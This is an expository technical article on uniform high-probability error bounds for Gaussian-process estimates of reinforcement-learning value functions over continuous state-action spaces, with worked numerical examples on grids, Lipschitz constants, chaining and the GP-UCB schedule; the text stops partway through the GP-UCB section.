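# Uniform high-probability error bounds for learned value functions over continuous state-action spaces

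## What is a uniform error bound for a learned value function, and why is it hard in a continuous space?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent uses the rewards it receives to learn how to make a sequence of decisions. Many of its methods use a value function, which gives the expected future reward from following a policy, starting either from a given state or from a given action in that state. A value function learned from limited data has some error. An error bound is an upper limit on that error, and it is uniform if, with high probability, it holds for every state and action at once. This is fairly easy to achieve when there are only a few hundred states and actions. But most physical problems involve quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature, position and feed rate, so the bound has to cover infinitely many points even though the agent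 has tried only finitely many.

### The value function and the Bellman equation

At each step the agent observes a state s and chooses an action a. It receives a reward r with mean r̄(s, a), and the environment moves to a next state s′, possibly at random, with probabilities that depend on s and a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Q-function of the best policy, written Q*, assigns to each pair (s, a) the expected discounted return of taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

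Q*(s, a) = r̄(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ].

The maximum on the right is the value of the next state, V*(s′). Tasks with a fixed number of steps have a separate Q-function for each step and often no discounting. For these tasks, one solves the equation backwards from the last step. Bloor, Mowbray and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Q-learning for Sample-Efficient Experimentation*, where each run of the task is a real laboratory experiment and the agent can run only tens to hundreds of experiments.

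A small example has an exact solution. Suppose a machine has a setting s between 0 and 1. Each day it earns s, and the operator chooses tomorrow's setting a at a cost of a². The reward is s − a², the next state is a, and let γ be 0.8. An operator who looked only at today's reward would choose a = 0. Try V*(s) = s + C in the Bellman equation. It becomes C = max(0.8a − a²) + 0.8C, the maximum lies at a = 0.4, and C comes out at 0.8. Hence

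Q*(s, a) = s − a² + 0.8a + 0.64.

The best action is 0.4 in every state, and it is worth 0.16 more than the short-sighted choice.

A learning agent has neither formula. It sees a transition (s, a, r, s′) and forms a Bellman target, y = r + γ max over a′ of its current estimate at (s′, a′). From s = 0.5 and a = 0.4, the reward is 0.34 and the next state is 0.4, whose true value is 1.2, so the correct target is 0.34 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.30. If the agent's estimate of the next state's value is 0.1 too high, the target is 0.08 too high, and the agent cannot detect the error from the transition alone.

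### Gaussian process regression

Bounding the error of an estimate requires a method that also gives its uncertainty. A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. A kernel k(z, z′) sets the covariance between the function's values at two state-action pairs, z = (s, a) and z′, and so how similar those values should be. The squared-exponential kernel, exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2ℓ²), falls from 1 towards 0 as the points move apart, at a rate set by the lengthscale ℓ. Matérn kernels add a smoothness parameter and allow rougher functions.

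Given observations yᵢ = f(zᵢ) + noise, with independent Gaussian noise of variance λ and prior mean zero, the posterior is again a GP. Its mean and variance at any z are

μ_n(z) = k_n(z)ᵀ (K_n + λI)⁻¹ y

σ_n²(z) = k(z, z) − k_n(z)ᵀ (K_n + λI)⁻¹ k_n(z),

where K_n is the matrix of kernel values between the n observed points, k_n(z) is the vector of kernel values between those points and z, and y is the vector of observations. Take a single observation y₁ with k(z, z) = 1 and λ = 0.01. At the observed point the mean is 0.99y₁ and the standard deviation is about 0.10. At a point whose kernel value with the observed one is 0.5, the mean is 0.495y₁ and the standard deviation is 0.87, hardly below the prior's 1.

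For a fixed kernel and noise variance, the posterior standard deviation σ_n depends on where the agent has sampled, not on the observed values y. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, point out that one can therefore plan a sequence of measurements to reduce σ_n before taking any of them. But surprising values also leave σ_n unchanged, so it stays small near the data even if the kernel is far too smooth for the function or the targets are all wrong in the same direction. The formulas also assume independent noise, and Bellman targets violate that assumption because they share the errors of the same current estimate.

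GP methods for value functions are about two decades old; Bloor and colleagues date the first papers to 2003 and 2005. Engel, Mannor and Meir, in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process Temporal Difference Methods*, describe what they were reacting to. Earlier Bayesian work put a prior on the transition probabilities and rewards, which was practical only for small finite problems. They put the prior directly on the value function V of a fixed policy, and linked it to the data through

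rᵢ = V(sᵢ) − γV(sᵢ₊₁) + noise.

This equation is linear in V, so Gaussian assumptions give an exact Gaussian posterior. The maximum in the Bellman equation for Q* makes that equation nonlinear. Bloor and colleagues handle this by fitting one GP per time step, working backward from the last, and holding each fitted mean fixed while they compute the targets for the step before.

### Pointwise and uniform bounds

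The natural form for an error bound is |Q*(z) − μ_n(z)| ≤ w σ_n(z), where the confidence width w is the number of standard deviations that the bound allows. The probability can attach to this inequality in two places:

Pointwise: for every z, P( |Q*(z) − μ_n(z)| ≤ w σ_n(z) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Uniform: P( for every z, |Q*(z) − μ_n(z)| ≤ w σ_n(z) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) proves both pointwise and uniform bounds, the first as a step towards the second. Moving "for every z" inside the probability makes the claim much stronger. If a pointwise bound holds with probability 0.95 at each of 100 points, and the errors are independent, it holds at all of them with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Over a continuous domain, a pointwise bound ensures that the inequality fails on less than a fraction δ of the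 domain in expectation. But it doesn't control where the inequality fails, and a failure somewhere may be almost certain.

An agent that acts on its estimates tends to find the places where they are too high. The greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimate, and among actions of similar merit, that action's value has usually been overestimated. Even if the estimate for every action is correct on average over repeated datasets, the expected value of the largest estimate is at least the largest true value, because the mean of a maximum is never below the maximum of the means. With ten equally good actions and independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation σ, the largest estimate is too high by 1.54σ on average. With a hundred actions, it is too high by 2.51σ on average, which exceeds the 1.96σ of an ordinary 95% interval. Bellman targets use the same maximum, so overestimates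 at the next state can pass into the training data. They also use the estimate at actions a′ that the agent may never have tried in s′. Bloor and colleagues argue that the estimate must be accurate over a whole region because of this reliance on unvisited pairs.

The loss from a greedy choice shows exactly which points matter. Let a* be the best action in state s and â the greedy one. Since μ_n(s, a*) ≤ μ_n(s, â), adding and subtracting the estimates gives

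Q*(s, a*) − Q*(s, â) ≤ w σ_n(s, a*) + w σ_n(s, â),

provided the bound holds at both actions. The agent knows â but does not know a*, so it cannot check a pointwise bound there. A bound over all actions covers a* wherever it is. Srinivas and colleagues use the same device for optimisation. They found that maximising μ_n alone tends to get stuck at poor local optima, and they maximise μ_n + w σ_n instead. When the bound is uniform, the loss at each step is then at most 2w σ_n at the chosen point, a quantity the agent can compute.

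### The union bound, and where it stops

For finitely many pairs a uniform bound is easy. Suppose that Q* is itself a draw from the GP prior and that the noise is Gaussian with the stated variance. Given the data, the error at a fixed z is then Gaussian with standard deviation σ_n(z), and it exceeds w σ_n(z) in size with probability at most e^(−w²/2). By the union bound, the probability that it does so at any of M pairs is at most M e^(−w²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives

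w = √(2 log(M/δ)).

Each pair gets a failure probability of δ/M instead of δ. Srinivas and colleagues, who write β for w², also make the bound hold at all rounds of learning simultaneously. They give round n a share δ/π_n of the failure probability, with π_n = π²n²/6 so that the shares add up to δ, and M/δ becomes Mπ_n/δ. Because the argument conditions on the data already collected, it still holds when the agent uses earlier results to choose its next point.

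Because w depends on the number of state-action pairs only through a logarithm, it grows slowly as that number increases. With δ = 0.05 and a single round, w is 2.45 for one pair, 3.90 for a hundred and 5.80 for a million. A total of six state and action variables with ten values each gives a million pairs.

When M is infinite, δ/M is zero and w is infinite, so the formula gives no useful bound. For a countable list of points, one could instead allow failure probabilities of δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, with a width that grows down the list. But a continuous domain has uncountably many points, and only countably many of them can have positive failure probabilities if the total is finite. Every other point would need a failure probability of exactly zero, which is impossible for a Gaussian error with a finite width.

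The difficulty comes from the union bound, which adds the failure probabilities at each point as though the failures were separate events. If the function and its estimate are both smooth, the estimate's errors at two very close points are nearly equal, so including the second point should add almost nothing to the total failure probability. To use this, a proof has to bound how much the error can change between nearby points.

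### Three measures of smoothness and size

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if |f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ L‖z − z′‖ for all z and z′. For a differentiable function on a convex domain, L can be the maximum length of its gradient. In the machine example, the slope of Q* is 1 in s and 0.8 − 2a in a, so the gradient is longest at a = 1, which gives L = √(1 + 1.2²), about 1.56. Two state-action pairs 0.01 apart therefore differ in value by at most 0.016.

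The covering number of a domain is the smallest number of balls of radius τ needed to cover it. The centers of these balls form a grid that has a point within τ of every point in the domain. For a cube of edge r in d dimensions, Teutsch and colleagues use the upper bound (1 + √d r/(2τ))^d. With r = 1 and τ = 0.1, this is about 65 in two dimensions and 5.4 million in six. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2019) gives the simpler bound (1 + r/τ)^d, which a regular grid of Euclidean balls justifies only up to four dimensions. Its theorem applies the union bound over a finite grid, whose size is bounded using the covering number, and uses Lipschitz constants to extend the result between grid points.

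The third quantity belongs to the kernel. Every kernel generates a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), made up of weighted sums f = Σ cᵢ k(·, zᵢ) and their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

The norm limits the size of the function, since |f(z)| ≤ ‖f‖ √k(z, z), and it also penalises roughness. For example, two points with kernel value 0.99 are about a seventh of a lengthscale apart under the squared-exponential kernel. The smallest-norm RKHS function that equals 1 at both points has norm 1.00, but a function that equals 1 at one and −1 at the other must have a norm of at least 14.1. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) describes the penalty in terms of frequencies. For kernels that depend only on z − z′, the squared norm weights each frequency in f by the inverse of its strength in the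 kernel, so high frequencies that are weak in the kernel add heavily to the norm.

### Two readings of "the true function"

The derivation for M pairs assumed that Q* is a random draw from the GP prior. Under this Bayesian interpretation, the probability 1 − δ is taken over both the function and the noise. The value function of a particular reactor is fixed, but Engel and colleagues defend modeling it as random to represent the agent's uncertainty. The agent does not know the transition probabilities or rewards, so it is uncertain about the value function they determine.

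In the frequentist reading, Q* is a fixed, unknown function with ‖Q*‖ ≤ B for some known B, and only the noise is random. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, argue that control with safety guarantees needs this reading. An engineer has one plant, and a bound that holds for 95% of the plants a prior might generate could fail for this one every time. The posterior alone does not give a frequentist bound, but Kanagawa and colleagues show that, with noise-free data, σ_n(z) equals the worst error at z over all functions of norm 1. The error is then at most B σ_n(z) at every z simultaneously, and this holds with certainty and without a union bound. When the data are noisy, the proof must also control the effect of the noise at all points together.

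For the usual kernels, neither assumption is a special case of the other. One can write a GP draw as an infinite sum Z₁e₁ + Z₂e₂ + …, where the eᵢ are orthonormal functions in the RKHS and the Zᵢ are independent standard Gaussians. The first m terms have squared norm Z₁² + … + Z_m², which averages m and grows without limit. Kanagawa and colleagues caution that this argument is not a proof, because the sum need not converge in the RKHS norm, but a theorem confirms that a draw lies outside the RKHS with probability one whenever the RKHS is infinite-dimensional. A norm bound therefore excludes almost every draw, so a statement that holds for 95% of draws could fail for every function that satisfies the bound. With a Matérn kernel, draws have roughly d/2 fewer derivatives than functions in the RKHS, where d is the number of state and action variables. With six variables, the difference is about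 three derivatives.

Lederer and colleagues prefer to assume that the function is a random draw from the prior, partly because the RKHS is usually much smaller than the prior's support. For the squared-exponential kernel, the support includes every continuous function, while the RKHS contains only analytic functions, a stricter condition than infinite differentiability. This comparison somewhat overstates the prior's advantage, because the support includes every function that draws can approximate, while the draws themselves are infinitely differentiable with probability one. The maximum in the Bellman equation can easily produce a value function with a kink, which is in the support but lacks the smoothness of a draw. Such a function is also outside the RKHS, so the frequentist assumption doesn't cover it either.

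Whether the greedy action's estimated value is biased upward also depends on the reading. In the Bayesian reading, the data determine â, so given the data, Q*(s, â) still has mean μ_n(s, â) and standard deviation σ_n(s, â). If the prior is right, the estimate has no upward bias and a pointwise bound is enough for the greedy action. The bias of 1.54σ among ten actions arises in the frequentist reading, where the same noise produces both the errors and the choice of action. In either reading, the best action a* depends on the unknown function, and the agent still needs a bound that holds at a*.

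## How does a finite grid give a bound at every point?

The proof bounds the error at the points of a finite grid, then limits how much the error can change between them. Lederer and colleagues do this in the Bayesian reading. They assume that the unknown function f is drawn from the GP prior and has Lipschitz constant L_f on a closed and bounded domain, and that each of the n observations is f(zᵢ) plus independent Gaussian noise of variance λ. If f is Q*, an agent can make such observations at the last step of a task with a fixed number of steps, where Q* is the mean reward. Bellman targets for earlier steps break the independence assumption.

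Their Theorem 3.1 then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every z in the domain,

|f(z) − μ_n(z)| ≤ w σ_n(z) + (L_μ + L_f)τ + w ω_σ(τ), with w = √(2 log(M(τ)/δ)).

Here M(τ) is the covering number at grid resolution τ, which the user chooses, and L_μ is a Lipschitz constant of the posterior mean. The modulus of continuity ω_σ(τ) bounds how much σ_n can differ between two points at most τ apart. The term w σ_n(z) is the usual band of w standard deviations, and the remaining terms account for points that lie between grid points.

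### The derivation

At a single point z, the band fails with probability at most e^(−w²/2), as in the case of finitely many pairs. Given the data, the scaled error (f(z) − μ_n(z))/σ_n(z) is standard Gaussian. The standard Gaussian density at w + t equals the density at t multiplied by e^(−w²/2 − wt), and for positive t this factor is at most e^(−w²/2). Integrating over t > 0 shows that the scaled error exceeds w with probability at most ½e^(−w²/2). By symmetry, the same bound holds for the probability that it falls below −w, and adding the two bounds gives e^(−w²/2).

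The next step uses a grid of M(τ) points, chosen so that every point in the domain is within τ of a grid point. The earlier union bound for M pairs applies to this grid, so with the stated w, the band holds at all grid points simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

The last step involves no probability at all. Let z be any point and z′ a grid point within τ of it. By the triangle inequality,

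|f(z) − μ_n(z)| ≤ |f(z) − f(z′)| + |f(z′) − μ_n(z′)| + |μ_n(z′) − μ_n(z)| ≤ L_f τ + w σ_n(z′) + L_μ τ.

This bound still contains σ_n at the grid point z′. Since σ_n(z′) is at most σ_n(z) + ω_σ(τ), the theorem follows. The bound holds everywhere whenever the band holds on the grid and L_f is a valid Lipschitz constant.

### Which constants the data supply

The posterior mean is μ_n(z) = k_n(z)ᵀα, with α = (K_n + λI)⁻¹y. Let L_k be the Lipschitz constant of the kernel. Moving from z to z′ changes each of the n kernel values in k_n by at most L_k‖z − z′‖, so it changes the whole vector by at most √n L_k‖z − z′‖ in length. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

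L_μ ≤ L_k √n ‖α‖,

which anyone can compute from the kernel and the data. It is a pessimistic formula. The vector λα contains the residuals yᵢ − μ_n(zᵢ), so the right-hand side equals L_k n/λ times the root-mean-square residual, as if all n kernel terms pushed the mean in the same direction.

For ω_σ, Lederer and colleagues bound the change in the variance σ_n² and take a square root:

ω_σ(τ) ≤ √( 2L_k τ (1 + n ‖(K_n + λI)⁻¹‖ max k) ).

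Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2023), in *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors*, keep only the 1 in the inner brackets, which leaves √(2L_k τ). Standard deviations obey a triangle inequality, so σ_n(z) and σ_n(z′) differ by at most the posterior standard deviation of f(z) − f(z′). Conditioning on data cannot raise this above its prior value, √(k(z, z) + k(z′, z′) − 2k(z, z′)), which is at most √(2L_k‖z − z′‖). For smooth kernels that depend only on z − z′, the paper also derives a Lipschitz constant for σ_n. With a squared-exponential kernel of variance 1, this gives ω_σ(τ) = τ/ℓ.

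The choice of formula matters a lot in practice. Suppose the domain is the unit square, the kernel is squared-exponential with variance 1 and lengthscale 0.5, and there are 100 observations with λ = 0.01 and a root-mean-square residual of 0.1. Let δ = 0.05, and let f have the same Lipschitz constant as the Q-function in the machine example, L_f = 1.56. The kernel's Lipschitz constant is 1.21, and the formula for L_μ gives about 1,200.

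| τ | w | L_f τ | L_μ τ | w ω_σ(τ), 2019 formula | w ω_σ(τ), 2023, any kernel | w ω_σ(τ), 2023, this kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 4.80 | 0.016 | 12 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.096 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 7.12 | 0.000016 | 0.012 | 3.5 | 0.035 | 0.00014 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 8.85 | 0.000000016 | 0.000012 | 0.14 | 0.0014 | 0.00000018 |

The additive part is still 0.14 at τ = 10⁻⁸ with the 2019 formula, but 0.012 at τ = 10⁻⁵ with the kernel-specific version. Nearly all of the 0.012 comes from L_μ. A user can also reduce L_μ, because μ_n is a known function and the 2023 theorem accepts any valid Lipschitz constant for it, including a direct upper bound on its gradient.

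The theorem as printed in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2021) has an extra factor of τ in the Lipschitz constant of the variance, so readers should use the version in the proof. The printed formula would make w ω_σ(τ) too small by a factor of 1/√τ, which is 10,000 at τ = 10⁻⁸.

Only L_f concerns the unknown function. Lederer and colleagues note that in control problems it can often be obtained from a simple physical model. However, the theorem also assumes that f is a draw from the prior, and under most priors no fixed L_f holds for every draw. Knowing that f satisfies L_f therefore rules out some draws. If the prior gives probability p to functions that satisfy it, the failure probability among those functions can be as high as δ/p. This is close to δ when p is near 1, but it is 2δ if half of the prior's draws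 are steeper than L_f allows.

### What a finer grid costs

The grid exists only in the proof. No observation has to lie on it, and nobody evaluates f, μ_n or σ_n at its points. Only the number M(τ) enters the bound, and only through a logarithm. Lederer and colleagues accordingly call τ a "virtual grid constant" in their 2021 paper. On the unit cube in d dimensions, the count M(τ) ≤ (1 + √d/(2τ))^d gives

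w² = 2d log(1 + √d/(2τ)) + 2 log(1/δ).

Making the grid ten times finer adds about 4.6d to w², whatever the starting resolution. With δ = 0.05, the widths are:

| Dimensions | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.001 | τ = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 8.8 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 15.1 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 19.6 |

The pointwise 95% width is 1.96, so at τ = 0.01 the uniform band is about two and a half times as wide in two dimensions and more than five times as wide in ten. The grid has about 5,100 points in two dimensions and about 10²² in ten, and the latter is far more than any computer could store. A little of the extra width comes from the simple tail bound, not the grid. In two dimensions at τ = 0.01, using the exact Gaussian quantile would reduce the width from 4.80 to 4.42.

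The dimension d counts only the variables over which the bound has to hold. Teutsch and colleagues recommend restricting the grid to the part of the domain that matters. If a problem has six state variables and four action variables, and the agent needs to compare actions in one given state, a grid over the four action variables is enough. At τ = 0.01, this reduces the width from 10.4 to 6.6.

No single τ is best everywhere, because a coarser grid lowers w, which matters most where σ_n is large, but raises the additive part, which matters most where σ_n is small. In the unit-square example, if a direct calculation shows that the slope of μ_n is at most 2, the whole bound where σ_n is 0.03 is 0.28 with τ = 0.01 and 0.19 with τ = 0.001. Where σ_n is 0.5, the coarse grid gives the smaller bound, 2.53 compared with 2.85. In their 2023 simulations, Lederer and colleagues found it satisfactory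 to choose τ so small that the additive part is negligible, and they leave better rules for choosing τ as an open question. A simple improvement is to give each of the two grids a failure probability of δ/2 and use the smaller bound at each point. Both bounds then hold together with probability 1 − δ, and the example's bounds become 0.19 where σ_n is 0.03 and 2.61 where it is 0.5.

The logarithm depends on the thin tails of the Gaussian distribution. If only the error's variance were known, Chebyshev's inequality would limit the failure probability at one point to 1/w², and the union bound would require w = √(M/δ), which in two dimensions at τ = 0.01 is about 320 instead of 4.8. Teutsch and colleagues apply the grid argument to fixed functions and non-Gaussian noise. When they assume only a known bound on the noise variance, their width also grows with √M. They suggest either settling for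 a pointwise bound or cutting off extreme observations, which restores the logarithm but requires an upper limit on the size of f.

### Counting the grid points correctly

The count on the unit cube comes from dividing it into small cubes with a grid point at the center of each. The corners of a small cube with side h are √d h/2 from its center, so h can be at most 2τ/√d if every point is to be within τ of a grid point. Each axis then needs √d/(2τ) divisions, rounded up to a whole number, which is at most √d/(2τ) + 1.

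The simpler count in the 2019 paper, (1 + 1/τ)^d for the unit cube, has no √d. The cubic grid guarantees this count only up to four dimensions, where √d/2 is at most 1. From five to twelve dimensions, a more efficient arrangement of balls might still achieve it. From thirteen dimensions on, no arrangement can if τ is small, because a ball of radius 1 has a volume below 1 in those dimensions, and (1 + 1/τ)^d balls of radius τ have less total volume than the cube. The choice of count has a modest effect on the width. In ten dimensions at τ = 0.01, the width is 9.9 with the simpler count and 10.4 with the cubic grid.

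In their 2021 extension, Lederer and colleagues give the count for the unit cube as (√d/(2τ))^d. This has the right dependence on dimension but is not rounded up. In one dimension with τ = 0.3, it gives 1.67 intervals, but covering the unit interval takes two. At the resolutions in the table, the missing rounding changes w by less than 0.01, so it affects the rigor of the proof more than the numbers a user would compute. Teutsch and colleagues use the count with the added 1, which avoids both problems.

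### A Lipschitz constant from the prior

When L_f is unknown, we can derive a value for it from the prior that holds with high probability. Lederer and colleagues do this in their Theorem 3.2 using the derivatives of draws from the GP. They warn that the steepest slope of μ_n underestimates L_f, because the draws vary more than the GP's mean.

Differentiation is linear, so the partial derivative of a GP draw f along coordinate i is also a draw from a GP, with kernel ∂²k(z, z′)/∂zᵢ∂z′ᵢ. The theorem requires k to have continuous partial derivatives up to fourth order, which the squared-exponential kernel does. Let sᵢ be the largest standard deviation of this derivative process at any point, Lᵢ the Lipschitz constant of its kernel, and r the largest distance between two points of the domain. Bounding the size of each derivative process over the whole domain then gives a Lipschitz constant for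 f.

To find that limit, the proof first bounds the expected value of the maximum. It measures the distance between two points by the standard deviation of the difference between the process's values there, and counts how many points can lie more than ρ apart. For each ρ this number is at most (1 + 4rLᵢ/ρ²)^d. A classical inequality known as the metric entropy bound integrates the square root of its logarithm over all scales ρ up to sᵢ, and the result is

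E[ maximum of the derivative ] ≤ 12√(6d) max{ sᵢ, √(rLᵢ) }.

The Borell–TIS inequality then controls the deviation from this expectation. It states that the maximum of a zero-mean GP exceeds its expected value by c or more with probability at most exp(−c²/(2sᵢ²)), the same rate as for a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation sᵢ. The proof needs the limit for the derivative and for its negative, in each of d coordinates. It therefore applies the inequality 2d times with a failure probability of δ_L/(2d) each. With probability at least 1 − δ_L, the derivative along coordinate i never exceeds

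√(2 log(2d/δ_L)) sᵢ + 12√(6d) max{ sᵢ, √(rLᵢ) }

in size, and L_f is the Euclidean length of the vector of these d limits.

The grid argument can fail with probability δ, and the Lipschitz constant can fail to hold with probability δ_L, so the combined bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ_L. In two dimensions at τ = 0.01, splitting a total failure probability of 0.05 equally between the two, instead of giving all of it to the grid argument, raises w from 4.80 to 4.95.

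The resulting constant is safe but very loose. For the squared-exponential kernel with variance 1, Lederer and colleagues derive sᵢ = 1/ℓ and Lᵢ ≈ 1.38/ℓ³. On the unit square with ℓ = 0.5 and δ_L = 0.05, the Borell–TIS term is 5.9 and the expected-maximum term is 164. They add up to a bound of 170 on each derivative, which is 85 times the derivative's standard deviation at any one point, and L_f is about 240. Dividing δ_L by 100 raises L_f by less than 2%, because δ_L affects only the smaller term.

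Lederer and colleagues report similar looseness in a simulation with f(x) = 1 − sin(x₁) + 1/(1 + e^(−x₂)), whose slope never exceeds about 1.03. The theorem overestimated the Lipschitz constant by a factor of 10 to 100. They set τ to 10⁻⁸, so L_f contributed at most about a millionth, and w ω_σ(τ) dominated the additive part. Compensating for a 100-fold overestimate requires a grid 100 times finer. Starting from τ = 0.001, this raises w from 5.7 to 7.1 in two dimensions and from 12.4 to 15.7 in ten. A poor L_f therefore widens the band noticeably in high dimensions, even though it affects w only through a logarithm.

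The 2021 paper evaluates the integral over scales more carefully. In the example, this roughly halves the expected-maximum term, to 87, and lowers L_f to about 130. The paper states this limit for one coordinate and one sign at a time, so a Lipschitz constant still requires the division by 2d. Liu and Kok (2025), in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, work on reducing the constants. They study the expected maximum of a GP's values, for which one textbook proof gives a prefactor of e^(9/2)√(π/2), or about 113. That proof integrates a union bound that exceeds 1 over much of its range. Liu and Kok cap the bound at 1, since no probability can be larger, and integrate numerically, which reduces the prefactor to about 2.15. The same change should help with derivative processes.

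The prior's hyperparameters, such as its lengthscale, determine both L_f and σ_n, so a prior that is too smooth makes both too small. In 2021, Lederer and colleagues addressed this by adding a constraint to the hyperparameter fit. The constraint requires the prior's high-probability limit on the slope to be at least as large as any slope an engineer knows f reaches. But that limit is very loose, so the constraint excludes only priors that are far too smooth, and a prior whose typical slopes are several times too small can still pass.

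### Replacing the Lipschitz constant with finer grids

A sharper proof avoids L_f. Given the data, the error f − μ_n is a zero-mean GP with standard deviation σ_n, so the proof can use this distribution to bound how much the error changes between nearby points. The triangle inequality above is looser because it bounds the changes in f and μ_n separately and adds them, even though the two functions change in largely the same way where the data are dense.

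*Convergence Rates of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling for Efficient Global Optimization* (2026) uses this idea, which probabilists call chaining. The proof assigns half of δ to a coarse grid. It then halves the grid spacing repeatedly and rounds z to a point on every grid. The error at z equals the error at its coarse grid point plus the sum of the changes from each rounded point to the next. Each halving multiplies the number of possible changes by about 2^d, so the proof must allow more standard deviations at finer levels, but the number needed grows only like the square root of the level. The standard deviations of the changes shrink geometrically, so the sum converges. The proof applies the union bound to countably many changes, with failure probabilities that add up to at most δ, and continuity covers the remaining points.

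In the example on the unit square, chaining from a coarse grid with spacing 0.01 gives w = 5.1 and an additive part of about 0.31. With L_f = 240 and τ = 0.01, the theorem has an additive part of at least 2.4 from L_f alone. Chaining also needs no separate δ_L and works for rougher priors, because it requires only that the standard deviation of f(z) − f(z′) be at most a constant times some positive power of ‖z − z′‖. The roughest common Matérn kernel, whose draws are continuous but have no Lipschitz constant, meets this condition with a power of one half.

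## Why must the grid become finer as observations accumulate?

The bound so far covers a single data set, but a learning agent refits its estimate many times and needs a bound at every refit. This raises the width w even on a fixed grid, because the failure probability must be divided among the refits. The grid must also become finer, for two reasons. First, as σ_n falls, an additive part that was once negligible starts to dominate the bound. Second, the standard formulas for how fast μ_n and σ_n can vary give values that grow with n, so on a fixed grid they make the additive part larger with each new observation.

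### Sharing the failure probability over time

As with finitely many pairs, dividing δ among the rounds makes the bound hold simultaneously at all rounds t = 1, 2, 3, …. The shares used there, 6δ/(π²t²), add 2 log(π²t²/6) to w², and this term grows as 4 log t. Shares proportional to 1/(t log²(t + 1)) reduce the growth to slightly more than 2 log t. Decreasing shares cannot reduce it below 2 log t, because they must eventually fall below 1/t for their sum to be finite.

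The union bound makes the error bound looser than necessary, since successive posteriors rest on nearly the same data. But a valid bound on the scaled error must still grow with t. If the agent samples one point repeatedly, the scaled error there behaves like a sum of t independent noise terms divided by √t. By the law of the iterated logarithm, this ratio keeps returning to about √(2 log log t), which is only 2.0 at t = 1,000 but grows without limit, so any constant bound eventually fails with probability one.

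The round number t counts uses of the bound, not observations. An agent that runs 1,000 experiments in 20 batches and refits after each batch has 20 rounds, so 4 log t reaches 12.0, compared with 27.6 for 1,000 rounds.

### Keeping up with the shrinking uncertainty

Noise limits how fast σ_n can fall. If k(z, z) = 1 for every z, n observations with noise variance λ cannot bring σ_n(z) below √(λ/(n + λ)), which is its value when all n observations are at z. With λ = 0.01, this lower bound is about 0.01 after 100 observations and 0.001 after 10,000.

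The term L_f τ, by contrast, does not fall on a fixed grid. In two dimensions, with τ = 0.001, a single data set with w = 5.7, and the machine example's L_f = 1.56, L_f τ is 0.0016. After 100 observations, w σ_n is at least 0.057, so the grid hardly matters. After 10,000 observations, w σ_n can be as low as 0.0057, and L_f τ is more than a quarter of that. τ has to fall like 1/√n to keep the two terms in proportion at the best-sampled points, which adds d log n to w².

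### Slope bounds that grow with the data

Lederer and colleagues must refine the grid much faster because their bound on the slope of μ_n, L_k √n ‖α‖, grows in proportion to n. The vector α = (K_n + λI)⁻¹y has length of order √n if |f| is bounded, because the inverse matrix has norm at most 1/λ and y has length of order √n. Their bound on the continuity of σ_n grows as √n.

In the earlier unit-square example with τ fixed at 10⁻⁵, L_μ τ grows from 0.012 after 100 observations to 1.2 after 10,000 if the residuals stay the same size. Over the same range, w ω_σ(τ) rises from 3.5 to 35 under the 2019 formula.

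The largest term in the additive part is of order √(τ n log n), so it vanishes only if τ falls faster than 1/(n log n). Lederer and colleagues choose τ proportional to 1/n², which makes w² grow like log n. If the data make σ_n of order (log n)^(−1/2−ε) or smaller at every point, for some ε > 0, then with probability at least 1 − δ the largest error over the domain is of order (log n)^(−ε). Their main text gives the additive part as order 1/n, but the formula in their appendix gives √(log n/n). The theorem still holds, because both vanish faster than (log n)^(−ε).

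This requirement fails wherever the agent stops sampling, because σ_n levels off there while w keeps growing. The bound in those regions therefore gets wider as data accumulate elsewhere.

Much of this growth comes from the formulas rather than the functions themselves. The 2023 formulas for ω_σ do not contain n. Under a correct prior, the gradient of μ_n is the posterior mean of f's gradient, so μ_n is never steeper than the posterior expectation of f's steepest slope. Averaged over possible data sets, that expectation equals its value under the prior for every n, so the typical slope of μ_n does not grow. An agent that bounds this slope directly can refine its grid at the slower rate of 1/√n.

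### The GP-UCB schedule

The best-known refinement schedule comes from Srinivas and colleagues, whose algorithm is called GP-UCB (Gaussian process upper confidence bound). At round t, it picks the point z_t that maximises μ_{t−1}(z) + w_t σ_{t−1}(z) and observes f(z_t) with noise. Its regret at that round is f(z*) − f(z_t), where z* maximises f.

For a convex domain inside a cube of side r in d dimensions, they assume that draws from the prior are rarely steep. For some constants a and b, each partial derivative must satisfy

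P( the largest |∂f/∂z_j| over the domain exceeds L ) ≤ a e^(−(L/b)²).

Squared-exponential kernels and Matérn kernels with smoothness above 2 satisfy this condition. By the union bound over the d coordinates, with probability at least 1 − δ/4, no partial derivative exceeds L = b√(log(4da/δ)).

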